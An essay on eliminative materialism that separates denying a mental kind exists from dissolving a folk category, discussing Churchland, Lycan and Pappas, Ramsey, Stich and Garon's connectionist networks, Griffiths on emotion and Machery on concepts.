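# Eliminative materialism and category dissolution: does denying that a mental kind exists differ from replacing a folk concept?

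## Folk psychology, kinds and two ways a theory can change

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* defines its subject as the view that some or all of the mental states people ordinarily speak of, such as beliefs and desires, do not exist and will have no role in a mature science of the mind. The usual comparison is with demons. People once explained strange behaviour by demons, but now that we have better explanations, we say that demons never existed. In recent decades, other philosophers have accepted that people have emotions and feel pain, but they think that "emotion" or "pain" covers too many different things to be useful to scientists, who should drop the word or divide the category. Both groups have been called "eliminativist". Whether they should share the name depends on what happens to the things an old theory described when a better theory replaces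 it.

### Belief as a posit

Alice goes to her office, and a colleague explains that she wanted to send some e-mails and believed she could do it from there. Folk psychology is philosophers' term for this everyday practice of explaining people in terms of their beliefs, desires, feelings and other mental states, together with the assumptions behind it. Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. Alice's belief is directed at the proposition that she can send e-mail from her office.

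The example comes from *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon 1990), which adds a complication. Suppose Alice also wanted to talk to her research assistant and believed he would be at the office. Either pair of belief and desire could have sent her there, but people still think there is a fact about which one did. Perhaps she went because she wanted to talk to him, and her wish to send e-mail played no part, though it might have brought her in on another day. People who reason this way assume that beliefs and desires are distinct states, that each is about something in particular, and that each can act as a cause or fail to.

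Nobody sees Alice's belief, only her trip to the office, so belief is called a posit, meaning something assumed to exist because it would explain what is observed. The idea goes back to a story Wilfrid Sellars told in 1956, which *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1994) retells. In the story, a group of people have words only for public objects and their public properties. A genius among them, Jones, notices that the others behave intelligently even when they are not talking, and proposes that speech is the last stage of a process that begins with "inner speech". He teaches the others to explain one another's behaviour this way. Later they learn to apply the words to themselves, and with practice they can say "I am thinking that it will rain" without first watching their own behaviour. Their reports now feel direct, but they still use the words of a theory, in which Jones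 posited thoughts just as physicists posited molecules to explain the behaviour of gases. If Jones's theory is bad enough, every such report could be false.

Sellars invented Jones and did not think his theory was wrong. He used the story to loosen the conviction that people cannot be mistaken about their own thoughts. Stich and Ravenscroft raise the difficulty that ordinary people cannot state this supposed theory and do not teach it to their children. One answer from cognitive science is that people may hold the theory tacitly, much as speakers judge sentences by rules of grammar they could not write down. But "folk psychology" then has two senses, the information stored in people's heads and the theory implicit in their talk about minds. On some accounts the stored information makes no claims that could be true or false, and an eliminativist needs something that can be false. The Stanford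 Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this requires only that people have concepts of mental states and that those concepts attribute certain properties to the states. One can accept this and still doubt that everyday talk about the mind resembles a scientific theory.

### Reference and natural kinds

Reference is the relation between a word and what it picks out. "Venus", for example, picks out a planet. Philosophers call a word empty if it picks out nothing, as "unicorn" does. People can use an empty word fluently and even point at something while they use it. Cornman (1968), in *On the Elimination of 'Sensations' and Sensations*, describes someone who points to a real horn, a narwhal's, and mistakenly calls it a unicorn horn.

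A natural kind is a category whose members share enough properties, for a common reason, to support inferences from some members to others. Gold is a standard example. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can expect the same of the next, because the atomic structure that determines the melting point is the same in both. The objects in a kitchen drawer are not a natural kind, because being in the same drawer gives no such basis for inferring the properties of one from those of another.

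Psychologists rely on kinds too. In an example from Ramsey and his co-authors, a memory researcher tells subjects that the policeman arrested the hippie and expects them to remember it with a certain probability. The researcher thereby treats the people who remember it as a natural kind for psychology, however much they differ in other ways. This assumption about how minds work could be false.

It could fail without anyone's words being empty. "Pet" and "clothing" pick out perfectly real things, and there is no science of either.

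### Demons, light and weeds

Showing that a theory is false does not show that the things it described are unreal. Ptolemy was badly wrong about what planets are and how they move, yet Ramsey and colleagues think it would be something of a joke to say that Copernicus and Galileo proved Ptolemy's planets not to exist. Astronomers kept the planets but rejected the crystal spheres, the transparent shells that were supposed to carry the planets, so a single change of theory can preserve one posit and discard another.

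Light went the way of the planets. Physicists gave up a good deal of what people had believed about it and ended by identifying it with a form of electromagnetic radiation. At no stage did they have cause to announce that there was no such thing as light. Identifying what an older theory spoke of with something in a newer one is called reduction, and other examples are temperature, which physicists identified with the mean kinetic energy of molecules, and genes, which biologists identified with sequences of bases. A change of theory that keeps the old posits, or reduces them to new ones, is ontologically conservative. (An ontology is an inventory of what exists.)

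The move from demonology to modern psychiatry and neurology was ontologically radical. Nothing in current accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit with supernatural powers closely enough to be identified as a demon. Elimination is the claim that a concept, like that of a demon, refers to nothing.

Instead of denying that demons exist, we could say that they were neurological disorders all along and that our ancestors were mistaken about their nature. Chemists could likewise have said that phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, exists and is oxygen, and that earlier chemists had some of its properties wrong. Ramsey and colleagues ask why we don't say such things, and admit that they have no formula for answering. They suggest comparing the old posits with the new ones. If the two seem "deeply and fundamentally different", the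 change was probably radical, but nobody has a measure of such difference, so they call the verdict "a judgment call". This is uncomfortable, since whether beliefs exist should not depend on how different two descriptions happen to seem to a reader. Demons and light are still clearly different cases, however, and an eliminativist about belief predicts that belief will turn out to be like demons.

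Weeds fit neither pattern. A gardener who calls a dandelion a weed says something true about a real plant. But whether a plant counts as a weed depends largely on whether people want it where it grows, and the category cuts across the groupings that botanists use. Learning about the roots of one weed gives a botanist no reason to expect the same of weeds in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia, which gives this example, concludes that it would be wrong to deny that weeds exist, but that the concept has no place in botany.

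The word "demon" never picks out anything. "Weed" picks out real plants, but no botanical type matches the general word. "Light" has both real instances and a single scientific counterpart. To propose dissolving a mental category is to say that it has real members but that scientists should break it into several kinds of their own. Philosophers have argued in roughly this way about emotion, concepts, pain and consciousness.

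We can't conclude much about whether a kind exists just from whether its name is still used. Doctors no longer diagnose "consumption", but the word referred to a real disease, tuberculosis. A science can drop a term because the term referred to nothing, because a better label replaced it, or because it covered too many different things.

### How the distinction arose

The philosophers who first proposed doing without mental states did not keep these possibilities separate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they wavered between saying that there are only brain states and no mental states, and saying that mental states exist but are just brain states. The first claim treats sensations like demons, which we now think never existed, while the second treats them like light, which we still think exists but now identify with electromagnetic radiation. Rorty's *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy,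 and Categories* (1965) made the problem acute by appearing to assert both claims.

Cornman's 1968 paper gave eliminative materialism its name. He used the term for attempts to eliminate mental phenomena, in contrast to "reductive materialism", on which a pain is a physical event, presumably the stimulation of nerve fibres called C-fibres. Cornman opposed the view he named, as Tümkaya (2026) points out in *Method Before Ontology*. In its simplest version, the view is that sensations are unnecessary posits, because bodily states would explain behaviour just as well. In a companion paper, *Mental Terms, Theoretical Terms, and Materialism*, Cornman replied that sensations are not posits, because people have pains rather than inferring them to explain something.

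In Rorty's subtler version, as Cornman read it, the word "sensation" picks out brain processes, and yet there are no sensations. Cornman argued that this is consistent, though it looks contradictory. What people called Zeus's thunderbolts were electrical discharges, which exist, but there are no thunderbolts of Zeus. He then argued that this parallel does not support denying sensations. Someone who reports a thunderbolt of Zeus implies that Zeus exists, and can be wrong about that, whereas someone who reports a pain need not imply that any further hidden thing exists. A person who gave up the vocabulary of sensation would also be unable to say that a pain was sharp or throbbing, since no sentence of neurophysiology means the same.

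Four years later came Lycan and Pappas (1972), in *What is eliminative materialism?*, who denied that there was any stable view of this sort to discuss. They set out two positions a materialist can hold. Sensations exist and are not distinct from brain processes, which is the reductive view; or there are no sensations, and the word is as empty as "unicorn", which they called strong eliminative materialism. Rorty wanted to stand somewhere between. Their argument that nobody can do so takes the form of a dilemma about the concept of a sensation:

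- Suppose that being a sensation rules out being a brain process. Materialists hold that any sensations there are must be brain processes, so they have to conclude that there are none. That is the strong view.
- Suppose that it does not rule this out. "Sensation" is an ordinary English noun, and if it picks out things that exist, the English sentence "There are sensations" is true. On Rorty's account it picks out brain processes, and brain processes exist. So there are sensations, and they are brain processes, which is the reductive view.

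Lycan and Pappas concede that the second half does not prove the middle position incoherent, because it rests on facts that might have been otherwise, such as the existence of brain processes. But those facts are hard to dispute, and the same reasoning counts against Cornman's thunderbolt example. If "Zeus's thunderbolt" picked out electrical discharges, it would be true that there are thunderbolts of Zeus. It is more natural to say that people pointed at a discharge while using words that picked out nothing. What a speaker points at can differ from what the speaker's words refer to, and the middle position seems to have depended on treating the two as the same.

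Rorty did not want to say that everyone who has ever complained of a pain was mistaken. Perhaps a person who says "I am in pain" believes only that something hurts, and takes no view on whether it is a brain process or a state of the soul. Lycan and Pappas find this appealing but think it changes nothing. A materialist who denies only that there are non-physical sensations can accept the complaint as true, but that view is reductive. If the materialist denies that there are sensations of any kind, the person's belief that something hurts is false.

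Steven Savitt followed in 1974 with the distinction between conservative and radical theory change. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, William Ramsey, himself a party to the present dispute, credits Savitt's paper and Lycan and Pappas's with making clear what eliminative materialists claim. Tümkaya maintains instead that Quine and Rorty already saw the difference between eliminating and reducing, and denied that it mattered much. If so, they had already declined to make the choice that Lycan and Pappas pressed on them.

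Weeds are hard to fit into this choice, even for someone who accepts it. Suppose "pain" always picks out something real, but a different sort of thing on different occasions, so that no single neural kind corresponds to the word. Strong eliminative materialism about pain is then false, because the word does refer. The reductive view looks true by Lycan and Pappas's definition, which requires only that each pain be some brain process or other. Yet scientists could not identify pain with a single thing in the new science, as they did with light, and they might well stop using the category. Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, denies that this is elimination. Is dissolving a category a form of elimination, a form of piecemeal reduction, or neither?

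## How an argument that beliefs do not exist works

Most arguments for eliminating a mental state have been about belief. In outline the argument has two premises, which Ramsey sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

1. People share a concept of belief, and the concept includes requirements that any state must meet to be a belief.
2. Nothing comes close to meeting those requirements.

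If both are true, there are no beliefs.

For the first premise, an eliminativist has to find some feature that nothing could lack and still be a belief. A common opinion about beliefs is not enough. Ptolemy was wrong that the planets go round the earth, but the planets still exist, because going round the earth was never a requirement for being a planet. The second premise is a negative claim about the whole mind, at every level of description. A neuroscientist who finds nothing belief-like among neurons has not established it, because beliefs might stand to neurons as a program stands to a computer's circuits. The premise also has to rule out anything that "comes close", since a state that met most of the requirements might simply be a belief with a few surprising properties. How close is close enough is a question about reference, and David Lewis's account of theoretical terms offers one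 answer.

Neither premise requires folk psychology to be a scientific theory. To use Ramsey's example, people can deny that cherubs exist, though cherubs were presumably never part of a scientific theory. The argument would also work if people predict one another by simulation, as some psychologists and philosophers think. On that account, someone predicts what a friend will do by feeding pretend beliefs and desires into her own decision-making and seeing what decision results. She needs no theory of the mind to do this, but she does need the concept of a belief, and the states that really drive decisions might not fit that concept at all.

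William Lycan nevertheless lists the rejection of the "theory" view among the common arguments against eliminativism, because it would undercut every known defence of eliminativism. He and Ramsey could both be right. The bare argument does not depend on folk psychology being a theory, but most of the reasons philosophers have offered for the second premise are criticisms of folk psychology as a theory, and these would not apply if it is not one.

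Mental fictionalists attack the first premise more directly, by denying that people mean their talk of beliefs literally. Toon holds that ascribing a belief is a kind of make-believe, closer to calling an athlete "on fire" than to diagnosing demonic possession, so no discovery about the brain could show it to be false. Ramsey objects with the example of a defence lawyer who argues that her client cannot have acted on the alleged beliefs and desires, because such states are not real and never cause anything. Most people would find this argument absurd, but Ramsey thinks they should not if they had only been pretending that such states exist.

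### Churchland's case against folk psychology

Paul Churchland makes the best-known case for the second premise in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He first states some laws of folk psychology. For example, someone who fears that p wants p not to be true, and someone who believes that p and that if p then q will also believe that q, barring confusion or distraction. These laws have the same form as laws of physics. Newton's second law, that a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m, uses a relation between numbers, while the law about belief uses a relation between propositions, namely that q follows from p and "if p then q".

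Churchland also holds that the laws fix what the words mean, as laws do for theoretical terms in general. A criticism of the theory can therefore become a claim about what exists. If a belief is a state that obeys roughly these laws, and no state does, then there are no beliefs.

Churchland first argues that folk psychology explains little about mental illness, sleep, differences in intelligence, or how a fielder catches a fly ball on the run. It does especially badly with learning, which it treats as storing and manipulating propositional attitudes. Infants have to learn how to do that, so the theory cannot explain how they begin. Folk psychology also covers less than it once did. People used to explain the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy. They now apply such explanations literally only to human beings and the higher animals, and Churchland thinks that even there we explain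 behavior hardly better than Sophocles did.

He thinks folk psychology's greatest weakness is its poor fit with other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience are merging into one account of human beings that does not include belief or desire. He compares folk psychology to alchemy at the time modern chemistry was taking shape. Still, in 1981 he did not rule out a successful reduction, and claimed only that we should take elimination seriously as a possibility.

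The gaps and the stagnation give weak support even to that. A theory of belief seems no worse for not explaining sleep than a theory of earthquakes is for not explaining rain. Defenders add that folk psychology has inspired productive research in scientific psychology. Poor fit is more serious, because it bears on whether anything in the brain could be a belief. Horgan and Woodward reply that Churchland asks for an implausibly tight match between folk psychology and lower-level theories. Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does rather than by what it is made of, have a principled reason to agree. If many different physical arrangements can play the role of a belief, belief need not correspond to any category in neuroscience.

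Churchland answers the functionalists with a parody. Alchemists attributed the shine and melting of metals to a spirit called mercury. Suppose an alchemist had redefined "ensouled by mercury" as a functional state consisting of dispositions to reflect light, liquefy when heated, and so on. He could then have accepted everything the chemists discovered and still insisted that alchemy described a more abstract level of organisation. The same trick would rescue phlogiston, so we cannot defend a theory just by calling its posits functional.

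Awkwardly for the parody, its new definition implies that many things are ensouled by mercury, because many things shine and melt. The category's flaw is that it has no unity a chemist could use. Botanists have the same complaint about weeds, and it is not a reason to say that nothing belongs to the category.

### Predictive success and the austere reading

People predict one another's behavior very well by attributing beliefs and desires, and many philosophers think the best explanation is that folk psychology is roughly true. Eliminativists reply that believers in phlogiston and vital spirits were also impressed by their theories, and that people tend to overlook the failures of a theory they are attached to.

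Dennett (1991), in *Two Contrasts*, calls folk psychology "an extraordinarily powerful source of prediction", but he thinks it is a craft rather than a theory. People have built a theory around the craft, and that theory may well be false. *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism*, university lecture notes on his chapter, compares this to a good pilot who has mistaken ideas about why aeroplanes stay up. Churchland had made a similar remark about the alchemists, who got what control they had over metals more from lore they learned as apprentices than from the theory of spirits. The success of folk psychology therefore shows that talk of beliefs tracks something, but not that this thing has all the features we ascribe to beliefs. An eliminativist still has to explain why the craft works so often.

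Other defenders accept that folk psychology is a theory but think it commits people to very little. On Egan's version of this view, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), beliefs are internal states that represent things as being so and help cause behaviour and other mental states. Folk psychology, on this view, includes no claims about what beliefs are made of or how the mind stores them. Children of about six can explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires, but there is no sign that they have opinions about cognitive architecture. Adults mostly agree about who believes what, although they know almost nothing about the mechanisms involved.

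Folk psychology could still be false on this reading. Egan imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists control its limbs and voice remotely. The robot may have no beliefs, and any it does have do not cause its behavior. If most people were like that, folk psychology would be false, but she thinks only a scenario this fantastic would clearly refute it.

Egan's evidence about children is weaker than it looks, because a child can rely on an assumption without having an opinion about it. A six-year-old who says that Tom went to the kitchen for a biscuit, and not to see the dog, is treating two desires as separate causes, whatever she thinks about brains. Egan grants that folk psychology makes such an assumption, but she disagrees with Ramsey and his co-authors about what it would take for the assumption to be true.

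### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues made the second premise much more specific in 1990 by describing a type of model in which they could find nothing that counts as a belief. They argued that if models of this type are right about human memory, there are no beliefs. They did not argue that the models were right, and they pointed out that anyone who finds the conclusion preposterous can use the argument against the models instead.

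They rely on the assumption behind Alice's trip to the office, that beliefs have content and act as separate causes. They call it "propositional modularity", a label they take from Stich's 1983 case against belief. It also implies that a person can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry, for example, wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. When the butler says that he spent the evening at the hotel and came back on that train, Clouseau concludes that he is lying. Either belief would have been enough, but as with Alice, people assume that there is a fact about which one led him to that conclusion.

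Older models of memory meet this requirement easily. In a semantic network, each remembered proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts involved, so a modeller can delete one proposition and leave the rest alone. A connectionist network consists of simple units that excite or inhibit one another through connections of different strengths, called weights. It usually has some hidden units between the input and output units. A learning procedure adjusts the weights, and a number called a bias for each hidden and output unit, until the network gives the right outputs. The argument concerns only networks that spread information widely over their weights and whose hidden units have no obvious meaning individually. Psychologists must also offer these networks as rivals to older models of memory, rather than as accounts of how those models are implemented.

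As an example, Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 sentences, ten true ("Dogs have fur", "Cats have paws", "Fish have gills") and six false ("Fish have legs", "Cats have gills"), each encoded as a string of 16 ones and zeros. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network could then correctly classify some sentences it had not been trained on, with "Cats have legs" classified as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

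Network A evidently stores the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stores only that. Each weight helps to encode many sentences, and the network uses many weights, biases and hidden units to answer any question. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular sentence helped produce an answer. If Clouseau's memory worked like this, there would be no fact about whether he had reasoned from his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train.

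They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network the addition would be easy to find, but Networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences was the belief that fish have eggs.

Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would any number of others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists, but these networks have nothing in common that connectionist theory could use in a generalisation. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that psychologists who accepted such models could not treat the people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural kind. They present this as another way of showing the same incompatibility, but it seems to be a different complaint. If every network contained a belief that dogs have fur, but these beliefs differed between networks, the category would be heterogeneous and its members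 would still exist. Only the lack of a separate state inside each network suggests that the word "belief" may refer to nothing.

When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on a particular pattern of activation, and several critics proposed that this pattern is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answer that people keep their beliefs when they are not using them. Most people who believe that kangaroos are marsupials have believed it for years and rarely think about it. The network, however, has the pattern only while it is processing the sentence. Another proposal is that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, as a dry sugar cube has a disposition to dissolve. These dispositions do last, but they all depend on the same weights, and Ramsey and colleagues cannot see what it would mean for one of them to act while another stayed idle.

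Ramsey and colleagues concede more to a third suggestion, that trained networks encode beliefs in a hidden way. A word processor may scatter a sentence over a computer's memory so that nobody could find it by looking, yet someone who understood the system could erase that sentence and no other. A similar encoding in trained networks would seriously weaken the argument, and Ramsey and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out. They think that critics have to show that it is likely. That may be fair, but the second premise still depends on whether such encodings are found, and researchers are now looking for them in language models.

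### Can a scattered belief be a cause?

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, offer a counterexample to the 1990 argument. They take that argument to assume that whenever the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them is active too. They describe a very simple network with distributed representations in which, Egan reports, one can add or delete a single representation. One such network would show that distributed storage does not rule out separate beliefs, provided that the features one can add and delete separately are the same ones that the network distributes. It would not show that brains work this way, or even that Network A does. Forster and Saidel regard folk psychology and connectionism as complementary theories that will develop together.

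Egan thinks the argument fails even without a counterexample. Its premise is that no separate part of the network represents a given proposition, and its conclusion is that the representation causes nothing. That follows only if a cause has to be a separate part, which nobody has shown. She compares this to genetics, where geneticists can go on saying that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia even if the laws of biochemistry never single out the complex of molecules that makes up the gene.

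The comparison shows that something can be a distinct cause at one level of description without being a distinct item at the level below. But geneticists can tell who has the gene and trace the difference it makes. A defender of belief needs a similar difference between Clouseau reasoning from his belief about the hotel and reasoning from his belief about the train, and the analogy does not supply one.

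According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dennett and John Heil both held in 1991 that folk psychology requires far less explicit, discrete structure than Ramsey, Stich and Garon supposed. Dennett thought it curious to try to refute folk psychology by refuting Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are sentences in an inner language. Strictly, that remark misses the 1990 argument, which depends on beliefs being separate states, whether or not they resemble sentences.

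He has a better point about how many beliefs people have. In an example from the lecture notes on Dennett, John believes that sheep do not dissolve in water, though he has never thought about it. It is hard to suppose that his brain contains a separate item for this belief. Dennett calls the beliefs that people have explicitly formulated "opinions", and the requirement that beliefs be separate items may hold for opinions but not for beliefs in general. But Clouseau has presumably thought about the hotel and the train, so his case remains a problem.

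### Denying beliefs without having any

Dennett also imagined a people who say they "have fatigues" when they are tired, and who think fatigues are things in the body. A scientist tells them that there are no fatigues. They reply that he should run round the block a few times and then see whether he believes in them. The scientist knows what it is to be tired, but he cannot say so in their language without mentioning fatigues. The lecture notes compare him to a cognitive scientist who says "I don't believe there are beliefs".

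Many critics think the claim that there are no beliefs refutes itself. C. D. Broad had already accused what he called "pure materialism" of contradicting itself in 1925. The usual argument is that nobody can assert something without believing it, so an eliminativist who asserts that there are no beliefs must have a belief, which makes the assertion false.

"There are no beliefs" is logically consistent, as is "Nobody is speaking." A problem arises only when someone asserts it, and only if assertion requires belief. That premise comes from folk psychology. Eliminativists hold that people make assertions, and do everything else we now explain by beliefs, without having any beliefs, so a critic who relies on the premise begs the question.

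Paul Churchland illustrates this with a parallel he took from Patricia Churchland. Someone in the seventeenth century denies the existence of vital spirit, the substance that supposedly makes living things alive. A defender answers that if this were true, the speaker would be dead and the words meaningless. The defender is assuming the theory in dispute. But biologists later explained what it is to be alive without appealing to vital spirit, and eliminativists have not yet given a comparable account of what it is to assert something.

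Paul Boghossian's version does not depend on assertion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argues that the reasons for denying that beliefs have content apply equally to sentences. If no sentence has conditions under which it would be true, it is unclear what an eliminativist could mean by calling folk psychology false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey reply that this too begs the question, since an eliminativist may reject the idea that meaning consists in truth conditions. They admit that finding another theory of meaning would be hard enough to make eliminativism implausible, but deny that this makes it incoherent. Boghossian's argument applies only to those who deny content, whereas the 1990 argument depends on whether beliefs are separate causes.

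Churchland later granted that holding that folk psychology is false conflicts with holding that there are no beliefs. According to *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism* (Tümkaya, 2022), he took the conflict as a sign of how deep the proposed change goes, and thought that some future vocabulary might express the denial without this problem. Tümkaya suggests that the objection matters only if eliminativism is a thesis about what exists, and prefers to read eliminativism as a call to free scientific psychology from folk categories. This reading avoids the objection but gives up the claim that there are no beliefs. A psychologist could stop using folk categories and still think that beliefs exist, just as weeds exist without being a scientific category.

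### What would have to be found

To establish that there are no beliefs, one would have to show that the ordinary concept requires separately active states. The evidence for that would come from how people use the word. If people learned that there was no fact about whether Clouseau had reasoned from the hotel or from the train, and still said that he believed both things, then separateness was only something they had assumed about beliefs, not a requirement of the concept. Cognitive scientists would also need a successful account of human memory and reasoning that contained no such states at any level, and they would need to have searched properly for hidden ones.

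Even then, the mismatch might show only that people had been wrong about beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues quote Lycan as willing to give up large parts of the common-sense theory of belief and still say that we are talking about belief. They object that a view this generous would also imply that phlogiston exists and is oxygen.

Churchland describes a future in which he thinks we could fairly speak of elimination. Neuroscientists describe a person's inner states as "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions, with laws for how they move and change. A sentence the person would confidently accept is a one-dimensional projection of one of these solids, like a shadow on a wall, and leaves most of it out. On the austere reading, however, if the solid behind "It is raining" causes someone to fetch an umbrella, the neuroscientists may have discovered what that belief is.

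## How an argument for breaking up a mental category works

Philosophers who argue for dissolving a mental category grant that its members exist and object only to putting them all in one group. Their argument usually runs roughly as follows:

1. The category covers several kinds of state or process.
2. These kinds differ in their mechanisms, in how they arise and in how they behave.
3. Few generalisations hold across all of them, apart from whatever people use to define the category.
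4. A science should classify things in ways that support generalisation.
5. So the science of the mind should drop the category and work with the narrower kinds.

The argument doesn't depend on what the ordinary concept requires, so it doesn't have to settle how many mistaken assumptions a concept can contain and still refer to something real, which was a problem for the case against belief. It also doesn't have to show that nothing in the mind fits the concept. Psychologists can support the first two premises with ordinary experiments. The conclusion is more modest, however, because it concerns only the categories a science should use.

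Things that work by different mechanisms can still share generalisations. Water, air and olive oil consist of very different molecules, yet the same equations describe how they flow. Different mechanisms make shared generalisations less likely, but researchers still have to look for them before concluding that there are none.

### Emotion and jade

Paul Griffiths made the best-known argument of this form in *What Emotions Really Are* (1997). He divided what people call emotions into three groups. Affect programs are fast, automatic responses, such as fear when something suddenly looms up. The facial expression, bodily changes and readiness to flee occur together, often before the person has judged whether there is any danger. Higher cognitive emotions, such as guilt about missing a friend's birthday, depend on thoughts about other people and what one owes them. Griffiths called the third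 group socially sustained pretences. A man who goes on a rampage after losing his job may be following a pattern his society recognises as the way people act when anger overwhelms them, though he does not think of himself as playing a part.

If Griffiths is right, a psychologist who works out how looming objects trigger fear has learned very little about guilt. The same division applies within particular emotions. Anger can be a sudden reaction that passes in seconds or a grievance that a person holds for years, so Griffiths thinks "anger", like "emotion", covers several kinds.

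In *Categorizing the Mental*, Hochstein quotes a 2004 passage in which Griffiths compares "emotion" with "jade". People use "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and Griffiths says that the word partially refers to each. For each mineral, a geologist has to separately investigate its properties, explain its origins, and predict how much of it an unexplored deposit will contain. Griffiths then says that there is "no such thing as emotion" in the same sense that there is no such thing as jade.

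Griffiths described his view as a form of eliminativism, but on his account emotion is more like jade than like unicorn horn. Jade exists, but some of it is nephrite and some is jadeite, which are different minerals. In the same way, Griffiths's argument gives us no reason to doubt that a frightened person is having an emotion, only a reason to doubt that this tells a scientist much.

He also restricts the claim to particular sciences. He says "domestic pet" is a poor category for studying anatomy or physiology but might be a good one in social psychology or in a theory of domestication. Emotion is a poor category for the properties that psychologists and neuroscientists investigate. Neil Levy argued similarly in 2011 that psychologists should abandon the notion of weakness of will.

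Griffiths's premise that few generalisations hold across emotions is the one most open to challenge. A defender of the category might say that fear, guilt and rage all respond to things that matter to the person and all compete for attention. Griffiths would have to show either that some emotions lack these features or that the features are too uninformative to justify a scientific category. Many emotion researchers resist dividing the field this way.

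### Three kinds of concept

In his *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, Machery (2009) argues that psychologists should give up the word "concept". He thinks psychologists use "a concept of dogs" to mean a body of information about dogs that a person stores in long-term memory and uses by default in most higher thinking, such as classifying things, drawing inferences and understanding speech. Philosophers tend to mean whatever enables someone to have beliefs and desires about dogs, and Machery's proposal does not concern that use.

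The words "by default" in this definition limit a concept to the information that comes to mind. Machery calls the rest background knowledge. For example, most people agree at once that a cheetah can outrun a man, although a day-old cheetah could not. They know about newborn cheetahs, but that knowledge does not come to mind when they read the sentence, so it is not part of their concept.

Psychologists have long argued over what this default information is like. Machery distinguishes three main answers:

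- A prototype is a body of statistical information about the features that members of a category typically have. A prototype of dogs might include barking and having four legs.
- An exemplar is a body of information about one particular member, such as Fido. On this view people think about dogs by using a set of remembered dogs.
- A theory, in the psychologists' sense, is a body of causal and functional knowledge, for example about why dogs bark.

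Psychologists have usually treated these as rival accounts of all concepts. Machery thinks a person typically has all three for the same category, and that each is a concept in its own right. Someone might use any of them to classify an animal as a dog. He calls this view the heterogeneity hypothesis and supports it by reviewing some thirty years of experiments.

A standard piece of evidence for prototypes is a 1975 study by Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis. They had students list the attributes of 20 items in each of six categories, such as fruit and furniture. The more attributes an item shared with others in its category, the better an example of the category people judged it to be, with correlations above 0.8 in every category. We would expect this result if people store a summary of typical features, but memories of particular pieces of fruit could also produce it, because a typical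 fruit resembles many other fruits.

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer (1978) designed an experiment in which the two accounts make different predictions. Participants learned to sort figures into two categories, A and B. The figures varied in four features, each with two values, so we can write each figure as a string of ones and zeros. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111. Category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The prototype of A is 1111, since each position has a one in most of the category's members.

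The figure 1110 shares three features with the prototype and 1010 shares only two, so someone who relied on the prototype should find 1110 easier. But 1010 differs by a single feature from two other members of A and from no member of B, whereas 1110 differs by a single feature from one other member of A and two members of B. Models based on exemplars usually give close matches extra weight. If each mismatch cuts the similarity between two figures to a fifth, and people choose a category in proportion to a figure's total similarity to its members, they should put 1010 in A about 92 per cent of the time and 1110 only about 76 per cent. Medin and Schaffer found that people learned 1010 with fewer errors than 1110. Machery calls this the exemplar effect and says that prototype theories do not naturally explain it. However, the figures were artificial, and the categories were so small that participants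 could hardly avoid memorising the members.

The evidence for theories includes a study by Julia Proffitt and colleagues (2000), who asked landscapers, taxonomists and park maintenance workers to judge the strength of inferences about trees. In one task, the experts considered two diseases, each found in a different kind of tree, and said which would affect more other kinds. A model based on similarity predicts that people will choose the disease of the more typical tree. The experts often reasoned instead about how a disease might spread or what made a tree vulnerable. Machery notes that expertise seems to encourage this sort of reasoning, so the study does not show that everyone reasons this way in everyday life.

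If people have several concepts of one category, those concepts should sometimes give conflicting answers. Scott Allen and Lee Brooks (1991) taught people an explicit rule for classifying imaginary animals and had them practise on a few examples. People made more mistakes when a new animal closely resembled a practised example from the wrong category, even though the rule gave the right answer. This is good evidence that a rule and remembered examples can operate at the same time.

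Separating prototypes from exemplars has been harder. A patient called E.P. had such severe amnesia that he could not recognise patterns he had seen before, yet he could still classify simple patterns of dots, as if he had stored a prototype but no exemplars. Other researchers then found that people could do well on this test without studying any patterns beforehand, by using short-term memory during the test. E.P.'s success therefore does not show that he had stored a prototype.

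James Virtel and Gualtiero Piccinini argued that Machery had no convincing evidence that people use prototypes and exemplars in distinct processes. Machery answered this and other criticisms in *The heterogeneity of knowledge representation and the elimination of concept* (2010). Even if people use prototypes and exemplars in the same kind of process, he said, they use theories in another, so there are still no generalisations about how all concepts are used. Virtel, in *A Response to Machery’s Response*, observed that this reply weakens the original argument. It leaves a division between similarity and causal reasoning, which is a real difference but a smaller one than Machery's book proposed.

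A person might instead have one concept of dogs with three parts. Machery responds with two tests for whether pieces of information belong to the same concept. Retrieving one should make it easier to retrieve the other, and the two should not produce conflicting judgments that the person treats as equally authoritative. He and Selja Seppälä found that between 20 and 80 per cent of people, depending on the pair of sentences, accepted both members of pairs like "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Machery takes this to suggest that a theory of tomatoes and a prototype of tomatoes are separate concepts.

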